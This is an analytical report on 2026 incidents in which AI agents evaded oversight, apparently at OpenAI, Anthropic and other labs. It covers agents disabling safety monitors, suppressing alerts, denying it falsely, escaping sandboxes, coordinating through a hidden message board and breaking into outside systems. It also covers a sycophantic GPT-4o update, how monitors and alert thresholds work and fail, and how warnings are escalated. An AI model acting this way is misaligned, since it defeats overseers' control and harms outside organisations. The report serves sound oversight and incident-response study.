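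OpenAI plans to use paired evaluations. For example, agents might do the same task twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an equally inconvenient but harmless component in its place. If agents removed both equally often, carelessness would be the better explanation. If they removed the monitor more often, that would be strong evidence that they were treating monitoring as something to get rid of. OpenAI will also rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

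Until those results exist, the carelessness explanation fits the instructions in both cases but fits the false denial less well. Either explanation weakens METR's conclusion, from its 44 incidents earlier in the year, that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The Engadget article *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* points out that by October, agents were disabling monitors during ordinary coding, with models already on sale to the public.

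### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic also found out late. It disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These are three of the four Anthropic cases described earlier, in which the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access.

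In principle, a very simple monitor could have caught them. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any outside traffic is an error, and a monitor can flag it without judging what the agent was trying to do. But the monitor needs a list of which tests are supposed to be offline. That list has to come from the people who designed the tests rather than from the settings, because the settings of a misconfigured test don't match what its designers intended.

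The cases at Google and Meta arose in tests run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Axios likens Meta's sandbox-escape behaviour to that of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The delay does not prove that they detected the incidents late, because a company may know about an incident for weeks before publishing anything.

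### How long detection took

The table gives the detection lag for incidents with at least some known dates, along with the Google and Meta cases. A blank cell means that the sources named here do not establish the information.

| Event | Event date | Detection date | Who detected it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | OpenAI | About 7 to 8 months |
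| OpenAI agents share files through the public internet | April 2026 | | OpenAI | |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | | At most about 4 months |
| OpenAI agents leave their first message on the package server | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | A team at OpenAI | About 14 days |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator rights over that server | 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | OpenAI responders, after an outage | 9 days |
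| OpenAI agents begin attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | 9 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | A security monitoring tool | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days |
| Agents exceed their limits in AISI's tests | From 25 July 2026 | 3 August 2026 | AISI, which told OpenAI | At most 9 days |
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent suppresses alerts | 3 October 2026 | | | |
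| GPT-6 Astra agent removes a monitor | By 6 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | | |
| Google and Meta models in Irregular's tests | | | | |

The first row combines two news reports. The Indian Express dates the upload to October 2025, and Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date for what appears to be the same case. The AISI dates come from OpenAI's account of outside evaluations. The Straits Times dates the Astra event to 6 October, while The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives that day as the date of discovery.

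The shortest known detection lags are nine or ten days. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in 13 hours, so with a lag of even nine days, any response that began with detection would have come too late to limit the damage.

A security monitor made the discovery in only one of these rows. In the others, the discovery came from a server failure, a victim, an outside tester or a team that happened to notice. At least three of the six cases OpenAI published in September have the same discovery date, 25 May, which suggests that somebody found them in a single review of old records. Such a review is worth doing, but the delay before discovery then depends on when someone decides to do it.

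The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from it. For the same reason, it cannot show whether detection is improving. OpenAI published the October cases on 20 October, so their lags could not exceed 17 days. An October case discovered in May 2027 would also belong in the table, and its lag might be as long as the one in the first row.

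In some cases, it is also unclear when the developer noticed the problem. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, but this does not establish how long it took to notice the posts.

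### Whether today's monitor would have caught the intrusion

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running at the time, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI also claims, based on preliminary experiments, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested.

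The timing makes OpenAI's claim of "more than a day" of warning plausible. The agents returned to the internet early on 8 July, and Hugging Face's credentials first leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, so a monitor would have had just over three days of forbidden activity to detect. If OpenAI means between one and two days, the alert would have come on 9 July or early on 10 July, when agents had already been online for over 28 hours and had built their message board.

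The test is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. OpenAI improved its methods in hindsight to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July, then reported that its monitor finds them. The replay of the long-horizon model's mistakes has the same weakness. A fair test would require freezing the monitor, then running it on incidents its designers had never seen, mixed in with ordinary runs.

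The ordinary runs matter because OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with its claim. A monitor that paged the security team every hour would also have paged it more than a day before the breach, but the team would soon have started ignoring it. A page also does not guarantee a decision to stop, as the alert of 27 June showed.

The October cases are the closest to a fair test of OpenAI's monitoring so far, because they happened after the company had expanded it. In the first case, the monitor recorded findings, but an agent had stopped them from reaching people. Replaying old transcripts through a monitor cannot reveal that kind of failure, because the monitor was not running when the agents acted, so they could not have interfered with it.

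Outsiders have not checked the result either. METR's inquiry excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, and METR did not see the company's report before publication. A check would not be hard to arrange, because METR has already worked with more than a thousand of the relevant transcripts on OpenAI's premises. It could count both the hits and the false alarms.

A newer model may also give the monitor less to read. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, GPT-6 Astra's model card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". A monitor that would have caught the July agents in time may be considerably slower to catch a model that writes down less of its plans.

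## Where to set the threshold for an alarm

A developer can always catch more out-of-bounds runs by making its monitor more sensitive, but its staff then have to deal with more false alarms. The best threshold depends mostly on how rare such runs are and how bad a pause is compared with a missed case.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer runs its agents a million times, and in 10 of those runs an agent really does go out of bounds. The monitor catches 90% of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990. The number of alerts is

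$$10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 9 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}009.$$

Nine of the 1,009 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. Only one in a thousand harmless runs sets off an alarm, but harmless runs outnumber the others by about 100,000 to one, so false alarms far outnumber true ones.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
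| The monitor catches all 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 43 runs per million are out of bounds | 38 | 1,000 | 3.7% |

A perfect detection rate barely changes the result, while a tenfold cut in wrong flags makes each alert about nine times as informative.

The last row uses a real frequency, based on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it broke into a real organisation's systems, or about 43 per million. This is a minimum, since a later review found another incident. It is also a poor guide to the frequency in ordinary work, because these were hacking tests with an unintended internet connection.

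Anthropic's later search of past transcripts had a much lower hit rate at its first stage, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts containing only four serious incidents. This was acceptable only because Claude did the second reading, which no human team could have done.

### When an alert justifies a pause

A low positive predictive value does not by itself mean that staff should ignore an alert. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is true, $K$ the cost of a needless pause and $L$ the loss from a missed case. Pausing has an expected cost of $(1-p)K$, and carrying on has an expected cost of $pL$. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

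$$pL > (1-p)K, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{K}{K+L}.$$

If a missed case is a thousand times as bad as a needless pause, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The alert in the example has a 0.9% probability of being true, nine times the threshold, so it justifies a pause. Over the million runs, pausing for every alert wastes 1,000$K$, while ignoring them all loses 9$L$, or 9,000$K$.

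Pausing after an alert stops being the better choice when $L$ falls below about 111 times $K$. Few developers could say whether their own ratio is 50 or 5,000, and they can't work it out from the formula. But staff who routinely ignore alerts of this quality are acting as if a missed case does less harm than 111 needless pauses, and a manager can ask whether any of them believe that.

The formula also holds only if a pause prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share $e$, the threshold becomes $K/(K+eL)$. With $L$ still a thousand times $K$, a pause that prevents a tenth of the loss is worthwhile only at probabilities above about 1%, so the alert in the example would no longer justify one.

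$K$ varies greatly with what staff have to stop. Ending one agent's task disrupts almost nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. OpenAI's pause in training its latest models for release lasted two weeks. A developer that can stop a single run, or a single type of evaluation, can act on much weaker evidence than one that has to stop everything. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, which should lower $K$.

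The developer also bears most of $K$, while others may bear much of $L$, as Hugging Face did. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high.

### What a thousand alerts do to the staff

If each alert takes half an hour to check, 1,009 alerts take about 505 hours. If the million runs happen in a single week, checking the alerts is full-time work for 13 people. Each person would check 16 alerts a day and find a true one about every seven working days.

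Hospitals have the same trouble with patient monitors, and clinicians call the result alarm fatigue. In a 2015 study in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed care in a children's hospital. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action, almost the same share as in the million-run example. The more such alarms nurses had faced in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded to the next one. The study only observed nurses, so some of the delay may reflect good judgement. A nurse who has just checked on a child several times has reason to doubt another alarm. Someone reviewing AI alerts could reason the same way and be right nearly every time.

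The closest evidence from an AI developer concerns training environments, the tasks and scoring programs a model learns from. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one its monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct flag as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic does not say whether overwork was the reason. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

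A more sensitive monitor can lead reviewers to catch fewer true cases, because extra false alarms tire them. Suppose a new setting detects 95% of true cases instead of 90%, but doubles the false alarms. If the extra load reduces the share of true alerts that reviewers recognise from 80% to 60%, they will act on 57% of true cases, down from 72%. The cost rule above leaves out this effect because it treats each alert in isolation.

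### Adding up weak evidence

Raising the threshold for single alerts would relieve the staff, but it would also throw away weak signals that mean something together. A running sum keeps them. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this method, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954 for quality control in industry. Let $x_t$ be the number of agents that a monitor sees probing servers outside their task on day $t$. Then

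$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ sits above the usual daily count, so in ordinary times the sum keeps falling back to zero. The zero floor prevents a long quiet spell from building up credit that would hide a later rise.

Suppose the usual count is 10 a day and the developer wants to detect a rise to 14. The developer sets $k$ halfway between the two, at 12, and $h$ at 10.

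| Day | Count $x_t$ | $x_t - 12$ | Running sum $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 (alarm) |

None of these days looks alarming on its own, and a rule that raises an alarm only when a single day has 20 or more events would have missed the pattern. If events occur independently at a steady average rate, so that the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, each rule gives a false alarm less than twice a year. But after a lasting rise to 14 events a day, the running sum takes about six days on average to raise an alarm, while the single-day rule takes about 13.

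However, agents do not act independently. One agent can leave a note that sends 50 others to the same server, and that burst would trigger the alarm at once. Daily counts would also have been too slow in July, when agents reached Hugging Face's credentials just over three days after reaching their first outside website. Hourly counts might have been fast enough.

The monitor OpenAI built after the GitHub episode already applies a related idea within a single session. Such a monitor would not add up traces that hundreds of agents each leave once.

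### Grouping alerts that share a cause

Grouping alerts by cause saves reviewers' time without making the monitor less sensitive. If 600 of the thousand false alerts come from one broken task, a single investigation can clear all 600.

Combining flags from different monitors can also strengthen the evidence. In the million-run example, the odds that a given run is out of bounds start at about 1 to 100,000. A flag is 900 times as likely on an out-of-bounds run as on a harmless one (0.9/0.001), so it raises the odds to 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. A second flag from a monitor that errs for unrelated reasons multiplies the odds by 900 again, to 8.1, or a probability of 89%. Two alerts that would each look like noise in separate queues are therefore strong evidence together. But if both monitors make the same mistake for the same reason, the second flag adds nothing, and staff who treat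 it as independent evidence will be badly overconfident.

Much depends on how the warnings are grouped. The port sweep of 27 June came from ExploitGym, a hacking test, so anyone who filed it under ExploitGym had an innocent explanation for it. Filing it under the package server would have put it alongside the message board and the forbidden internet access that another team had seen a month earlier. OpenAI says nobody yet understood the "broader containment and alignment implications" of those two discoveries. The responders would not have gained that understanding from a shared file, but they would have learned that the board was at least a month old and that agents had already used the server to get online.

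### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The probability that an alert is true does not measure how close the event came to disaster, which nuclear regulators estimate separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. The programme's first major report came out in June 1982 and covered 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

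The programme identifies events that would have left a reactor core without enough cooling if other things had also failed. Analysts map the failures that did occur onto the accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, called the conditional core damage probability. When equipment was only out of service for a while, they calculate how much that raised the probability of core damage over the period. The NRC classes either kind of event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. NRC guidance also covers review by the plant's operator for results of at least one in 10,000.

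An invented case shows how the score works. A storm cuts a plant off from the grid. Core damage would now require both emergency generators to fail, with a probability of 1 in 30 each, and the staff to fail to restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 20. If these failures are independent, the score is

$$\frac{1}{30} \times \frac{1}{30} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{18{,}000} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-5},$$

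which makes the storm a precursor. If one generator had been in pieces for repair that night, the score would be 1/600, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$, and the same storm would be a significant precursor. The plant suffers no more harm in the second case, but it has fewer defences left.

To do the same, an AI developer would need an end state as definite as core damage. One candidate is agents gaining administrator control over another company's production systems. The developer would also need to identify the barriers that stand in the way, such as the sandbox, the network filter and the monitor, and measure how often each one fails. It could do this by having agents try to break through the barriers under supervision, as Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to do with their sandboxes.

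Multiplying the rates together would be harder to justify than in a power station, because agents search for the weakest barrier and can tell other agents where it is. Even a barrier that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 has a 70% chance of failing at least once against 1,200 independent attempts ($1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$), and about 1,200 agents used the message board in July. A developer's models and barriers also change within months, so measured rates would soon go out of date.

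The nuclear programme also has more data. It evaluates experience from plants across the United States, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public dashboard of every precursor since the programme began. The NRC also uses the scores to judge its own performance. In the late 1990s its target was no more than one significant precursor a year, and it later lowered the target to zero. AI developers have no common scale on which to base a similar target.

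The scores come from analysis after an event, so people on call couldn't use them to decide whether to stop a run. But they could help a developer decide in advance which kinds of event warrant paging someone at night.

### The rules that developers have adopted

After the intrusion, OpenAI set time limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

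Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account people carry it out. In August the company was still working on a way to end evaluations when nobody responds to an alert, so an evaluation could keep running if an alert at night went unanswered.

The rule reverses the usual burden of proof, since staff need a reason to let the activity continue. OpenAI doesn't put a number on "conclusively", but if it means 99.9% certain, staff will pause whenever the probability of a true alarm is above 0.1%. That threshold suits a loss a thousand times as bad as a pause. The rule applies only to alerts the monitor has put in the top category, so the effective threshold also depends on how the monitor rates alerts. Neither of the October cases, in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, received the top rating.

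According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of one) and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

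The extra stage is meant to cut false alarms. If an investigator in the million-run example kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about eight true and 50 false alerts would reach the staff. The positive predictive value would rise from 0.9% to about 14%, but the system would miss about one more case.

For training, OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds for when to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. The August report gives no numbers for the thresholds or the list.

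Anthropic stops the agent before investigating. Its new classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly has internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has published no deadline for the human's response, but a deadline matters less when the task is already over. A false alarm ends only one task, so the classifier can act on weak evidence. In training, Anthropic uses a modified version meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

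Anthropic has also stopped work on a larger scale before confirming a problem. On 23 July, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It identified the three break-ins the next day. It is unclear whether Google, Meta and xAI have comparable rules.

### The alert of 27 June under these rules

Under the 30-minute rule, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue would probably have had to pause it. They could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had investigated and confirmed that agents were misusing the package server.

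The rule has a gap, though, because a tired responder might record an alert as a false positive if it has an obvious explanation, as the sweep did. OpenAI would need to reserve that term for activity that somebody had authorised. The alert also came from a network security tool, whereas the rule belongs to the system that monitors models, so a similar alert today might not get the top rating. The planned list of behaviours looks more reliable in this case, because it appears to include both things the responders described, the message board and the route to other machines.

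Anthropic's classifier would probably have treated the sweep as aggressive probing and ended that agent's task. But the message board and the agents' administrator accounts would have remained in place, and other agents could have continued.

Here, the $p$ in the cost rule has to be the probability that letting the agents continue would lead to serious harm, because by the end of the investigation it was practically certain that they were out of bounds. If $L$ was a thousand times $K$, the staff needed to be more than 99.9% sure that continuing would not lead to serious harm. Even if $L$ was only ten times $K$, they needed to be about 91% sure. OpenAI has not said what odds the staff had in mind, or whether they thought in such terms at all.

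After the July outage, OpenAI stopped its hacking evaluations for up to two days, which is some evidence that $K$ is tolerable for a pause of that length. But agents were back online within hours of the restart, so $e$, the share of the loss that the pause prevented, was close to zero. The 30-minute rule covers only the decision to stop, and OpenAI plans to decide separately who may approve a restart.

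## Who received the warnings and who could stop the work

By 5 July 2026, people at OpenAI had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the server's failure that day did not know that the board existed. A warning inside a company helps only if it reaches somebody who understands it and has the authority to act on it, and the people who understand a warning often lack that authority. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer wants) contributed to the incident.

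### A security fault to patch

The responders on 5 July shut the intruder out and repaired the system, as security teams normally do. This works well against a human attacker, who is outside the company and has to find another way in. But these intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, and the company started more of them on 7 July.

A security team mostly wants to know how an intruder got in, while alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended, want to know why an agent tried to get in and whether the next one will try too. The two groups could judge the message board very differently. The agents first built it with a login OpenAI had issued, on a server meant for storing files, so a security engineer might see it as minor misuse. An alignment researcher would see that agents in separate runs were now working together. Their scores no longer measured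 what one agent could do alone, and anything one agent discovered could outlast its own run.

The responders probably had the messages, but someone still had to think that notes between agents were worth reading. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline, so the rebuild removed the board from use but presumably did not destroy its contents.

OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and can take several specialist teams to recognise. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that models had twice broken out of containment inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Each time, he says, the company detected the breakout and believed it had fixed the problem. Saxe has no inside knowledge of the case, but his account agrees with OpenAI's chronology.

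The wider debate is split in the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that AI safety researchers largely saw an alignment crisis, while cybersecurity practitioners saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. The essay says both views are partly right and calls the polarisation counterproductive. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, says the two fields also clash over who gets to decide whether AI is safe.

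Whoever is on call should need to worry less about the cause than it seems, because agents with administrator rights over a company server are a reason to stop the run on either view. The cause matters much more when deciding whether to restart, because repairing a server does not change the agents. Classifying the July compromise as a security problem therefore probably did the most harm on 7 July, when people would naturally have asked whether the server was fixed, which it was.

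A gap between security and alignment teams explains the events of late May less well. An unnamed team noticed the board then. If that was an alignment team, people with the right training saw the right signal but had either nowhere to report it or no power to act on it themselves.

### Ninety-seven emails and no owner

Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million through a software fault on the morning of 1 August 2012. One of its systems had been emailing staff about the fault for an hour and a half beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the morning's events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

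In late July, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that routed customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. The eighth server would therefore keep sending orders long after it had filled the customer's request. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring one to do so.

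From about 8:01, orders for pre-market trading triggered emails that named the routing system and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff had received 97 of these emails by 9:30, when the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In the 45 minutes after the market opened, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

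Ninety-seven chances to notice something sounds like a lot. Suppose the group had ten members and each had an independent 1% chance of opening any one email. The probability that nobody opened any of them would be

$$0.99^{970} \approx 0.00006,$$

or about 1 in 17,000. But the chances were not independent, because people who have learned to skip a type of message skip all of it. To them, 97 copies are worth little more than one. Sending more warnings down the same channel would not have helped, whereas giving one person the job of reading that channel might have.

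Knight also had no rule on when to disconnect and no procedures for responding to such an incident. Senior staff could see large positions building up after the market opened, but engineers looked for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Disconnecting before looking for the cause would have cost far less, even if the alarm had turned out to be false.

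OpenAI seems to have had a similar gap. In its action plan, the company promises "clear visibility and ownership" for safety, security and alignment concerns, which suggests that no one clearly owned these concerns in July. Knight's emails were a clearer warning because they named the faulty function, whereas a stray file on OpenAI's package server did not indicate what agents would do two months later. But OpenAI had more than six weeks to respond after a team saw the board, while Knight had only 89 minutes.

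### Testers' doubts and good numbers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about the decision to launch.

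OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who had the new version with those of everyone else. Both sets of results looked good, but none of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the staff's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

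The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed because people tend to like flattery. An A/B test of what users like will favour a flattering model, and a reward based on thumbs-up clicks pushes training in the same direction. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without correcting this bias. The testers' unease was vague, but it was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

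Unlike the 97 emails, this warning reached the people deciding whether to launch. They gave it too little weight, because the testers could give an opinion but could not block the launch. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The promise is sensible, but it could also hold up harmless updates, since testers presumably have doubts about some of those too. OpenAI has not said how often testers have doubted updates that turned out to be fine.

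The promise also applied only to launches. A rule that lets testers block a release would not have applied to the research model behind most of the July intrusion, because that model was never going to be released.

### A schedule to keep

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The report says executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

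If this is accurate, the executives understood the warning and had the power to act on it. The employees had asked about monitoring but received a reply about dates. The people best placed to order a pause also wanted the release on time.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. He did not address the emails in his reported comments.

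The executives may also have had a better reason than the schedule for running the tests soon, though it was not a reason to run them without the extra monitoring the employees were asking for. The tests help OpenAI choose a model's safeguards, so delaying them also delays safety information. Someone who trusted the sandbox could reasonably have thought a quick test safer than a slow one.

Reporters viewed messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so there is documentary support for the warnings. The source for the executives' reply is less clear, and the claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word. The employees are anonymous because they had no authority to speak publicly, so readers cannot judge what they were in a position to know. The employees may be the same two people who wrote the emails. The report does not quote the emails, date them more closely than "months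 before", name the executives who received them or identify the tests. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the full exchange. Until someone publishes it, the claim that employees raised the monitoring problem in advance is safer than the claim that schedule pressure caused the intrusion. Even with monitors, the agents might not have been stopped if staff had handled the alerts as they did on 27 June.

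Two outside groups told the Times under their own names about similar treatment, though their reports were about software flaws. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, and the company at first objected to their approach. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, sat in OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws until the analyst Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded well, but warnings that depend on personal contacts will often fail when the sender has none.

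A later Reuters investigation, as relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, cited five people familiar with the matter who said security concerns had reached both OpenAI's executives and its board. The concerns were about broad access to internal documents and poorly checked software tools, including internal testing tools that researchers often changed without a rigorous security review of every change. OpenAI replied that it protects its most sensitive projects separately and regularly checks the security of its tools. The Reuters account makes it more plausible that employees' warnings met with little response, but it does not confirm the emails about monitoring, and the two groups of sources could overlap.

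### What Turner, Vaughan and Westrum would expect

Sociologists have studied missed warnings for half a century, mostly in mines, railways, aircraft and spacecraft. Three of them offer different explanations for why warnings are missed, and each would leave different evidence if it were true.

| Idea | What it predicts | Best fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's incubation period | Faults build up unseen because they conflict with what people believe about the danger | Knight's unused code; the July server repair | GPT-4o, because the decision-makers heard the doubts |
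| Vaughan's normalisation of deviance | Staff notice a departure from the rules, see no harm and accept more next time | The alert of 27 June, though weakly | Knight, because nobody knew of the fault to accept it |
| Vaughan's structural secrecy | Each group acts sensibly on the part it can see, and nobody hides anything | The leaders of 5 July | The employees' emails, which reached executives |
| Westrum's information flow | An organisation's culture decides what happens to messengers | The employees' emails, if the Times is right | OpenAI as a whole, because its responses varied |

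Barry Turner read official British inquiries into disasters for *Man-made Disasters* (1978). He used the term "incubation period" for the time when events that contradict accepted beliefs about hazards pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Knight Capital's incubation period lasted from 2003, when the firm stopped using Power Peg, to the morning in 2012 when Power Peg ran again.

Turner also described decoys, which are well-defined problems that distract from a worse one. In 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. As Turner tells it, residents had believed that the danger came from very fine, wet waste. Once they had an agreement that nobody would tip it there, they no longer saw the ordinary waste going onto the heap as a major threat. The administrator-level compromise of 5 July may have been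 a decoy too, because it was a real and urgent problem that OpenAI could fix, and fixing it felt like dealing with the danger.

Turner started from disasters and worked backwards, so his work cannot show how many organisations have the same blind spots and never suffer for them. He also found that organisations tend to dismiss warnings from outsiders, and the treatment of Hacktron and Objective-See resembles this pattern.

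Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A seal in a booster rocket failed, and seven people died. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgement. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan found that people had followed their organisation's rules as they understood them, whereas others had concluded that managers knowingly risked lives.

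Normalisation of deviance should therefore leave written records of growing acceptance. The on-call staff of 27 June recognised that agents were misusing the server and let them continue, which fits, but a single decision cannot show that acceptance grew over time. The several earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents launched software with monitoring switched off may be more informative. If staff saw those cases at the time and let them pass, that would be close to what Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI has not said how its staff reacted.

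The decision to launch Challenger resembles the GPT-4o decision more closely. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Managers asked them to quantify their concern, but the engineer Roger Boisjoly could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". In both cases, people with relevant experience sensed a problem they could not measure, and they worked in an organisation that expected measurements.

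Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that dividing work between groups hides information even when nobody intends it. Each group sees only a part, and summaries lose detail as they pass up to leaders. This fits 5 July very well. If the idea is right, leaders should also act once they have the whole picture, and they largely did. On 20 July, the day responders connected the agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether.

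If the Times report is accurate, OpenAI's executives had the information and did not act, which structural secrecy would not explain. Better channels between teams can address structural secrecy, but they don't help when the person who receives the warning has already decided to keep going. In that case, the company has to give someone else the power to stop the work. OpenAI may have both problems, and there is too little public evidence to tell which contributed more.

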